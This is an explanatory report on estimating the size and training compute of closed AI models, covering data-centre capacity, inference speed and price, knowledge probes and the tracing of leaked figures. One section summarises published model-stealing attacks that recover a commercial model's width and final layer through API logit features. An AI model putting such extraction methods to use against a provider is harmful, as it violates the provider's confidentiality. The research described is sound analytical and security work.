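The top of a Speculative interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom because the error can go either way. Epoch AI's methods guide gives GPT-4 this grade because the estimate rests on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions developers who disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, and such vague statements can also lead to a Speculative grade. Its charts mark Speculative models with a small question mark, but someone who copies the numbers into a spreadsheet loses that warning unless they also copy the grade.

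The grades are broad categories and often overstate the uncertainty. Llama 3.1 405B is graded Confident, which covers 1.3e25 to 1.1e26, although the published figures narrow it to roughly 3.8e25 to 4.5e25. For Claude Opus 4, the Speculative interval runs from 4.8e24 to 4.7e27, but Epoch AI's note on the model gives 5e25 to 2e26 as the probable range. Each grade also applies to parameters, data and compute together and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a well-known parameter count can therefore have a poor grade because outsiders don't know how much text its developer used.

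### How much could a developer have used?

Outsiders can often estimate an upper limit on the compute used in a training run from the number of chips the company has, even when they know nothing about the model. They can work out roughly how many it has because data centres are too large to hide and investors follow chip sales closely.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database begins with cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in satellite images, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Permits for backup generators are a further check.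 Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for the building's size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them. As of December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

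The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the power capacity. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 watts including its share of the server and other computing equipment. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2, a Memphis site that belongs to SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), at 946 megawatts, enough for about 650,000 H100s. But newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI had projected that the site would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time.

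Estimating the most compute a training run could use also requires a limit on how long the run could last. Chips and methods keep improving, so at some point a developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 14 months. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for nine months, in 8-bit precision and at 40 percent utilization, would use about 2e28 FLOP, more than 500 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

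The actual runs are probably far smaller. Epoch AI lists SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and companies often don't disclose how they divide a site. Even a company with a site to itself can run many jobs there at once. The limit for a single site can also be too low, because developers can spread one training run over several sites.

Outsiders can avoid that last problem by estimating all the chips a company uses, which limits how much compute it could use for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is fairly narrow because OpenAI had disclosed its total power capacity. For Google DeepMind, the interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but that total is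 less helpful because about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and advertising and recommendation systems use part of the rest. Worldwide sales figures are an even weaker limit on any one company, and they rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

A company uses most of its chips for work other than training its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. In 2024, it spent $5 billion on compute for research and development, and the final runs of its released models, including GPT-4.5, took about a tenth of that. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, $5 billion buys 3.6e27 FLOP, so an upper limit on training compute based on that budget would be at least ten times the compute of any single run. If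 final runs took the same share of research and development compute in 2025, a limit based on all of OpenAI's chips would be about 20 times the compute of those runs combined.

Epoch AI calculated the one-tenth figure partly from its own assumptions about GPT-4.5's cluster, so the figure cannot be used to check the GPT-4.5 estimate. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, which were also below a quarter, are more independent evidence because both companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market and have published most of their models.

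Even a loose limit on a developer's computing power can rule out part of a Speculative interval. The interval for Claude Opus 4 has an upper end of 4.7e27 FLOP, which would take 500,000 H100s nine months at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much on cloud compute that year, which suggests it had about 160,000. Using all 160,000 for nine months would have produced about 1.5e27 FLOP, a third of the interval's upper end. The chip count doesn't raise the lower end, because Anthropic could have used any fraction of its chips for Opus 4.

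## What do price, speed and answers reveal about a model's size?

The rule of six requires the number of active parameters, which the most secretive companies withhold. They still sell access to their models, and a model's size affects how fast it writes, what its answers cost to produce and how many facts it can recall. Researchers have estimated size from speed, price and factual recall, as well as from the probabilities a model assigns to its words and the delay before it answers. Some of these methods estimate active parameters, and others estimate total parameters.

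### Speed and price

A chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and has to read them before it can calculate with them. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it needs its active parameters again for every token. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read, limits the size of a model that writes at a given speed:

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

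Suppose a customer receives 100 tokens per second from a server with eight H100s. Together, the chips can read 26.8 terabytes per second, or 268 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second that each token takes. If each parameter takes up one byte (8 bits), the model has at most 268 billion active parameters. If the chips reach only half their peak bandwidth, the limit is 134 billion.

The customer sees only the speed, and has to guess the rest. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double the limit. So would using 16 chips, if they lost no time communicating, but chips that share a model have to exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at Epoch AI, gives a simple formula for a dense model on short texts, which holds as long as reading takes longer than arithmetic:

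time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip)

With Erdil's figure of four exchanges per layer, Llama 3.1 405B in 8-bit would generate about 59 tokens per second on eight H100s and 100 tokens per second on 18. The speed would peak at about 119 tokens per second on 39 chips, after which the extra communication would take more time than the faster reading saved. A dense model with three times the 134 billion parameters above could therefore also generate 100 tokens per second.

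Erdil calls the formula crude, but its predictions roughly match the speeds of the fastest services running on NVIDIA chips. In 2024, these ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, both within a factor of two of the speeds Erdil calculated. Providers can get around the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so reading the large model's parameters once can yield more than one token.

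Prices are harder to interpret because a provider answers many users at once. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains that requests processed together share a single reading of the parameters, so the cost per token falls in proportion to the number of requests. At $2 per chip-hour, the eight-chip server above costs $16 an hour. A million tokens cost $44 if it generates 100 tokens per second for one user, and 44 cents if it does so for each of 100 users at once. By Erdil's formulas, the saving stops at about 300 users on H100s, when the arithmetic begins to take longer than reading the parameters. Beyond that point, the cost per token depends on the amount of arithmetic, and therefore on the number of active parameters.

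A customer does not know how full the batches are or how much of the price is profit. Erdil found that providers of open-weight models, which any provider can offer, appeared to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A company that is the only seller of a model has less reason to keep its price near cost. If it charges $10 per million tokens, a customer who assumes the chips cost $5 will estimate the model to be five times larger than a customer who assumes they cost $1.

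The price of output also includes the cost of rereading the context the model has stored for each user, which users in a batch cannot share. A commenter in *Model size scaling*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cost of an output token depends mainly on this stored context, while the cost of an input token depends on the number of active parameters. The model processes many input tokens at once, so arithmetic is the main expense. Input prices should therefore indicate the number of active parameters better than output prices do, though they too include an unknown profit.

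The speed of a mixture-of-experts model depends on how many parameters the server reads at each step, which is somewhere between the active and total counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a batch of 100 tokens would need about 96 percent of a layer's experts if the choices were random. On 16 H100s, reading the 37 billion active parameters would take 0.7 milliseconds, and reading all 671 billion would take 12.5. Speed still sets an upper limit on active parameters when a server is busy, but the true number may be far below it.

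Distillation and extra training data do not bias this method, because they improve a model without changing how many bytes the chips must read. Searching the web delays the start of an answer, but the model then generates text at about the same speed.

### Did models shrink after GPT-4?

The best-known estimates from price and speed come from Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter from December 2024. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, though OpenAI had not published the figure. If growth had continued at that pace, the best models would have been approaching 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil argued that they had instead shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

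| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

Erdil then calculated how fast and cheaply NVIDIA's H200 chips, rented at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. To match GPT-4o's speed at a plausible profit, a version had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to judge, because a very well optimized server might have run even the original GPT-4 at Claude's speed and price without making a loss. Erdil guessed 400 billion parameters, assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost and noting that the model barely slowed down on texts of 100,000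 tokens.

Open-weight models supported the claim that smaller models could outperform larger ones. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

Erdil also explained why developers would want smaller models. After ChatGPT's success, they had far more users than expected, which gave them more reason to train small models on more text. They had also learned to distil large models into small ones, which Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably done for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaling laws of 2022 recommended smaller models and more data than those of 2020 had. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, so speed became more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training data instead of enlarging the model.

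The evidence that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. A fall in price from $60 to $10 with a large gain in speed is hard to explain by profit margins alone, although better chips and fewer bits per parameter could account for part of it. The estimate of 200 billion parameters depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion and on GPT-4o having the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4. If OpenAI had moved to a sparser design, as DeepSeek did, GPT-4o could have been as fast with a much larger total.

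Erdil expected the shrinking to end, and gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

### Output probabilities and a model's width

To choose a token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of numbers produced by its last layer, and the length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, so 16,384 numbers determine all 128,000 scores.

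As a result, someone who had the full scores for 16,384 sufficiently different prompts could write the scores for any further prompt as a weighted sum of those. In linear algebra terms, the table of scores has a rank no greater than the model's width. An outsider with enough scores can find the rank, and so the width.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2024) showed that this worked on commercial services. Carlini's group also recovered the final table of parameters that turns the short list into scores, apart from an unknown rotation. Both groups relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens of their choice, which they used to work out scores that the service did not report. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural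 Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial providers have since removed the setting and now report only the probability of the token the model chose, perhaps in response to this work.

The width alone leaves the size open. Ellis and colleagues use a formula for dense models built like Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, and leaving out a negligible term, it comes to:

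parameters ≈ 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width

For Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives 8.0 billion parameters. With 16 layers instead, it would give about 4.5 billion. The formula squares the width, so a 10 percent error in width changes the estimate by about 20 percent.

The formula also assumes one feed-forward block per layer, but a mixture-of-experts model has many. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so the formula gives about 43 billion parameters. That is close to its 37 billion active parameters but far below its total of 671 billion. The match with the active count is partly a coincidence, because DeepSeek could have used more or larger experts per token without changing the width or the number of layers.

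### Response time and a model's depth

Ellis and colleagues then looked for a way around the providers' restrictions. Their method, NightVision, published in July 2026, uses only the probability of each chosen token and the service's response time. It first estimates the model's width. Because a single call now returns one probability instead of many, NightVision combines a very large number of calls to get probabilities for the same set of tokens across many prompts. It then looks in those probabilities for the same pattern as the 2024 work.

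The second step estimates the number of layers from the delay before the first token. For a long prompt, most of that delay comes from attention. Doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the work, and each extra layer repeats it:

delay ≈ a × layers × (prompt length)² × width + b

Ellis and colleagues found the constants a and b from models whose structure they knew. With the width from the first step, they could solve for the number of layers and put the width and layer count into the formula for parameters.

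The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four models. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and the parameter count were off by about 53 percent on average when the width was already known accurately. When the researchers used their own width estimates instead, the average error in the parameter count rose to about 65 percent. An estimate with that error could be 1.65 times the true size or about a third of it. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often above 100 percent because attention no longer dominated the delay.

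The sizes of commercial models would probably be harder to estimate. The constant a depends on the provider's chips and software, and Ellis and colleagues calibrated it on servers they controlled. Even on those servers, the Qwen 3.5 models followed a different line from the rest. They had not tested the timing step on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them, and their largest test model was a small fraction of the likely size of a leading model. Ellis and colleagues report no estimates for closed models.

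Cost is another obstacle. Estimating one model's width took a median of about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 even at $1 per million. The timing step needs only about 10 million tokens, but it requires the width.

Since NightVision measures a model's structure, distillation and extra training data should not affect its estimates. A web search would distort the timing by adding a delay unrelated to the model. NightVision's parameter count is that of a dense model with the same width and depth. For a mixture of experts, this is neither the active nor the total count.

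### What a model knows

A model can't work out the year a provincial museum opened, as it can the answers to many mathematics problems. To give the year, it must either look it up or have it stored in its parameters. In earlier experiments, models could store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits. A model that knows more of these obscure facts must therefore have more parameters.

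*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the size of closed models. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published the first version in April 2026. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li set the levels with six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model can answer it and the second cannot.

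The revised version, which covers models released up to June 2026, calibrates the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90 percent interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

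Knowledge scores are a more stable measure of size than most benchmark scores. Among open-weight models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month as developers found better methods. On Li's questions, the gain between September 2023 and June 2026 was too small to distinguish from zero. A curve fitted to older models should therefore still work for estimating the size of newer ones.

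The method's weakness is that small changes in the score produce large changes in the estimate. One percentage point corresponds to about 16 percent more parameters, and five points to twice as many. In April, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two problems. Li's paper described a penalty for wrong answers, but the code stopped each level's score from falling below zero, which raised the scores of small models that guess a lot. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or wrong, for instance because several researchers shared a name. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

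Sturb and LawrenceC did not have much confidence in the new number either, and took the change as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on such choices. In a reply to their post, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different scoring rules, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 defective questions and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Above a trillion parameters, the curve is based on open-weight models of only two sizes, about 1 and 1.6 trillion, so the true uncertainty is wider than that interval.

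How often a model declines to answer also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 percent of the questions in one of the harder levels, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent. Their overall scores were 51.1 and 72.6 percent, a gap that would make their estimated sizes differ by a factor of about 22 even if the two models are the same size. The estimates are 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes this gap to refusals as well. Estimates for models that often refuse are better read as lower bounds. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate benchmark of 6,000 questions that measures both factual recall and a model's recognition of what it doesn't know, which Li's score does not separate.

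Reasoning before answering can matter nearly as much. It raised scores by 2.3 points on average across 30 models, but by 17.3 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That was enough to multiply the model's estimated size about twelvefold, though its true size is the same with or without reasoning. For closed models, Li reports whichever mode scored higher.

The method mainly measures total parameters, since a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in any of its experts. Among 41 such models, total size explained 67 percent of the variation in scores and active size explained 41 percent. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this gap is partly an artefact, because most active counts fall in a narrow range. The typical errors were much closer, at a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

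Extra training data probably raises the estimates, because a model is more likely to store a fact that appears more often in training. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size, is about four times too large. The effect of distillation is unknown, and nobody in the discussion of the critique had tested it. Some readers suggested that a distilled model might look too large, and others replied that it should look like any small model trained for a long time, since it has no more room to store facts. Web search would make a model look far larger than it is, but Li argues that the models were not using it, because none answered more than about 28 percent of the most obscure questions.

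### Remembering famous texts

Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore took a more cautious approach in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (May 2026). Nikolić tested how well models could supply the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Almost every developer's training data contains these texts, so differences between models should mostly reflect how much each can memorize. Four obscure recent works served as a baseline for how well a model guesses words it has not memorized.

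Each model's results form a list of 444 accuracy figures, which Nikolić reduced to a single number, z, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. A second test, which compares two models text by text to decide whether one is significantly larger, was correct about 90 percent of the time. For models that might use a mixture of experts, Nikolić reports only a lower bound on the total size. This bound is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats.

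This bound was below the true total for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models in the evaluation, often far below. It was 151 billion for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, but only 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion. The table compares the bounds for four closed models with Li's revised estimates, all in billions of parameters.

| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound |
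|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 (677 to 6,900) | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 (503 to 5,100) | 433 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 (334 to 3,400) | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 (240 to 2,500) | 405 |

The figures are compatible, since a lower bound can be far below the true size. For Sonnet 4.6, the bound rules out the bottom of Li's interval. Nikolić also suggests that OpenAI has kept its main models near a fixed size while Anthropic's and Google's have grown. The open-weight results give little support for this. Four models with known totals from 397 billion to a trillion parameters received the same bound of 111 billion as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's models could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

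The method also depends on developers having trained on the famous texts about equally often. Nikolić shows that the texts rank similarly in difficulty across models, which is evidence that developers used a similar mix. But if one developer repeated all of the texts twice as often, the ranking would stay the same and its model would look larger than it was. Specialized training, such as heavy training on code, can make a model look too small because the model may forget the texts. Distillation might do the same if the model learned mostly from its teacher's answers and saw few of the original books. Web search and hidden reasoning would both inflate the results, and Nikolić left out models whose reasoning could not be turned off, including OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro.

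GPT-4o is one of the few closed models whose size has been estimated from price, knowledge and memorized text. Erdil estimated 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. On Li's curve, GPT-4o's score of 65.4 percent corresponds to about 390 billion, with an interval from roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. All three results are compatible with a total between about 120 and 400 billion.

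They agree less on how much smaller GPT-4o was than GPT-4. Erdil estimated that it was eight times smaller, while the 3.2-point gap between the two models' knowledge scores implies that it was only 1.6 times smaller. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on more text, so that it stored more facts per parameter, or used a sparser design that made a large model cheap to run.

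## Where do leaked and rumoured figures come from, and which held up?

The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters that Erdil assumed for GPT-4 came from people outside OpenAI who did not name their sources. Other widely quoted sizes began as guesses on websites, and a few came from a company's own documents or chief executive.

### GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters

In March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. On June 20, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving start-up Comma.ai, said on *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, for a total of 1.76 trillion. Hotz did not say where the numbers came from, and the show notes included a warning that this part of the conversation was "mostly rumor".

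Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied on Twitter, "i might have heard the same", and added that people passed such information around but did not want to say it aloud. His reply made the figure look better supported, but he and Hotz may have heard the rumour from the same source.

On July 10, Patel and Wong (2023) published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They wrote that they had gathered information "from many sources", none of which they named. The free part of the article says only that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters. The details were for paying subscribers, but someone posted them on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarizes them: about 1.8 trillion parameters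 in 120 layers, 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two experts used at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens.

The Decoder wrote that the new report confirmed most of what Hotz and others had shared. The totals agree, since 16 experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.78 trillion, but Hotz described half as many experts, each twice as large. Two of Patel and Wong's experts come to 222 billion parameters, so Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the same numbers. The rumour may also have started with SemiAnalysis, which had published an outline of GPT-4's design in January 2023, before the model came out. Readers could not tell whether the two accounts were independent.

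In a March 2024 keynote, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, featured a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) suggested that Huang had accidentally revealed GPT-4's size. NVIDIA also uses "GPT-MoE-1.8T" to advertise the training speed of its servers. A chart in Tirumala and Wong's (2024) Hot Chips conference presentation for NVIDIA places it beside GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose sizes are public. (This Wong is not Patel's co-author.) The label does not name GPT-4. NVIDIA sells chips to OpenAI and may have known the real size, but it could also have based its example on the leak, which came eight months before the keynote.

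Li's test of obscure facts is one check that does not depend on the leak. Thompson (2026), who maintains a widely used table of model sizes, reproduces Li's first estimates, which put GPT-4 at 666 billion parameters, with an interval from 223 billion to 2.0 trillion. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is just inside that interval. At that size, 13 trillion training tokens is about 7 per parameter, a third of the ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the test would underestimate the size of a model trained on so little text per parameter. The leaked figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

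### GPT-4's training compute

Anyone who accepts the leak can calculate GPT-4's training compute in two ways. The hardware figures appear in reposts such as Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software company's blog post: about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. The A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit. According to the leak, OpenAI reached about a third of that. For 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, this gives:

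25,000 × (8.2 × 10⁶) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × ⅓ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other way is to count operations. The leak puts the active parameters at about 280 billion, made up of 222 billion in the two experts and the rest in parts of the model that every token passes through. The rule of six gives:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two methods' results differ by only a few percent here. They differed by about 19 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta had published all the inputs.

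Such close agreement probably means that the inputs were not measured separately. Engineers usually calculate utilization by dividing the number of operations a model needs by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. For the leaked figures, that gives 36 percent over 90 days and 32 percent over 100 days. If the leaked utilization came from this calculation, the hardware method only returns the operation count that went into it. The leaked training cost of $63 million adds no independent evidence either. The leaked chip count and training time come to about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost that much at $1.10 an hour.

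The agreement shows that the leak is consistent with itself, which would be unlikely if someone had invented each number separately, but it can't reveal an error in the active parameters or the token count. If OpenAI had used two of Hotz's 220-billion-parameter experts for each token, the compute estimate would rise to about 3.9e25 FLOP. The leak also mentions about 2 trillion further tokens of fine-tuning for the image-reading version, which would add 15 percent.

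Epoch AI uses 2.1e25 for GPT-4 and grades it Speculative, which taken literally allows anything from about 7e23 to 6.5e26.

The leaked figure mattered for policy almost immediately. In its December 2023 questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission listed GPT-4 as above the 1e25 threshold and Google's Gemini as likely above it. The Commission may have had better information about GPT-4, but the public evidence was a leak that put its training compute at about twice the threshold, so "likely" would have suited GPT-4 too.

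### Two papers from Microsoft

Two Microsoft papers show that the company's researchers may not know the sizes of OpenAI's models, though many readers assume they do because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

*CODEFUSION* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) compared a small code-writing model with larger ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran ChatGPT. Its results table listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The Decoder presented GPT-3.5 as a sign that size probably matters less than the data and the training process.

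Singh and colleagues later withdrew the paper. In their notice, they called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had no direct knowledge of it and had relied on a single article, a Forbes piece from February 2023. That piece gave a figure of 20 billion parameters for ChatGPT in general and appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The withdrawal removes the evidence for the figure of 20 billion parameters but doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Better evidence came in 2024, when Finlayson and colleagues used output probabilities to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. A dense model that wide, built like Llama 3 8B, would have about 8 billion parameters. It would need nearly 90 layers to reach 20 billion, which is very deep for such a narrow model, and about 800 to reach GPT-3's 175 billion. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could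 have any of these totals, so the 20 billion figure is still neither confirmed nor ruled out.

The other paper, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), tested how well models find errors in doctors' notes. It put ChatGPT at about 175 billion parameters, almost nine times the figure in the withdrawn paper. It also gave sizes for GPT-4 (1.76 trillion), GPT-4o (200 billion), GPT-4o-mini (8 billion), o1-preview (300 billion) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (175 billion).

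Ben Abacha and colleagues said they had "mined" these size estimates from public articles, could not vouch for their accuracy, and included them only as context for the models' scores. A footnote lists five web pages, the first on Thompson's site. But the paper's main results table groups the models by these sizes without the warning.

In April 2025, *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) introduced the list as "the previously unknown model sizes of popular closed LLMs". A commenter later wrote in an online argument that Microsoft had leaked the size of GPT-4o. The list was a collection of outside estimates, which the authors had labelled as estimates, and not a leak. At least one estimate, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is doubtful, since Erdil put the model at 400 billion parameters in December 2024, the month the paper came out.

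### How repetition passes for confirmation

A figure can sound a little more certain each time someone repeats it. *GPT reverse engineering*, a web copy of the Twitter thread about GPT-4, introduces the 1.8 trillion figure with "We believe" but describes the mixture of experts as "Confirmed". Klu lists the chips, the training time and the 2.15e25 FLOP as "key facts". Longport's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023), published the day after the SemiAnalysis article, has "18 trillion parameters" in its headline, probably because of a translation error. By December 2024, Erdil stated the 1.8 trillion figure as plainly as GPT-3's published 175 billion.

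Estimates based on a leak can lose their caveats even faster than the leak itself. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reported Erdil's rough figure for GPT-4o as the finding of "new research". It kept "reportedly" for the leaked GPT-4 figure of 1.8 trillion, which Erdil had used to estimate GPT-4o's size.

The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o therefore appears in Erdil's article, The Decoder's report, the medical paper and Thompson's table, but only Erdil and Thompson made estimates. Thompson cites Erdil's estimate as a "useful external check" and describes it as a figure for o1, although the passage he quotes is about GPT-4o.

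Thompson gives a figure a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree on it, which is sensible if the signals are in fact independent. They include price, benchmark scores, news reports, credible rumours and private conversations with AI companies, and a rumour can influence several of these. For example, someone who already believes a model has a trillion parameters may assume a profit margin that makes its price fit that size.

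Two estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's size matched in early 2026, but the match soon disappeared when one was revised. The April version of Li's paper put the model at 5.3 trillion parameters, and Thompson counted this as a match with his own estimate of about 5 trillion. In the revised paper, 5 trillion is at the very top of the interval for Opus 4.6. Li also no longer stands by the April estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, which spread on Twitter. GPT-5.5's true size is still unknown.

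A compute figure in a database can rest on a guess about a model's size. Epoch AI estimated the compute of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company now called Z.ai, for a comparison of open and closed models. The developer had disclosed that it used about 10 trillion training tokens, but not the number of parameters. Epoch AI's analyst found a web page speculating that the model had 200 billion parameters, and noted that the page gave no source but thought the number plausible. Using the rule of six, Epoch AI calculated 1.2e25 FLOP and graded the estimate as accurate to within a factor of ten.

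The notes beside the entry record all of this, but someone who copies only the compute column sees a model 20 percent above the EU's threshold and can't tell that the figure depends on a stranger's guess about the model's size. A guess of 160 billion parameters would have put the model below the threshold.

### Figures from inside the companies

The most solid figures can be traced to a source inside the developer. In May 2023, CNBC reported from internal Google documents that PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had published neither number, but its technical report said that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and used more training compute. The leaked figures are consistent with both statements, though the statements are too general to confirm them exactly. The leaked parameter count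 is well below PaLM's 540 billion, and the rule of six gives 7.3e24 FLOP, about three times PaLM's total. The documents were also better evidence than the unnamed sources behind the GPT-4 figures, because a reporter had seen the numbers in writing.

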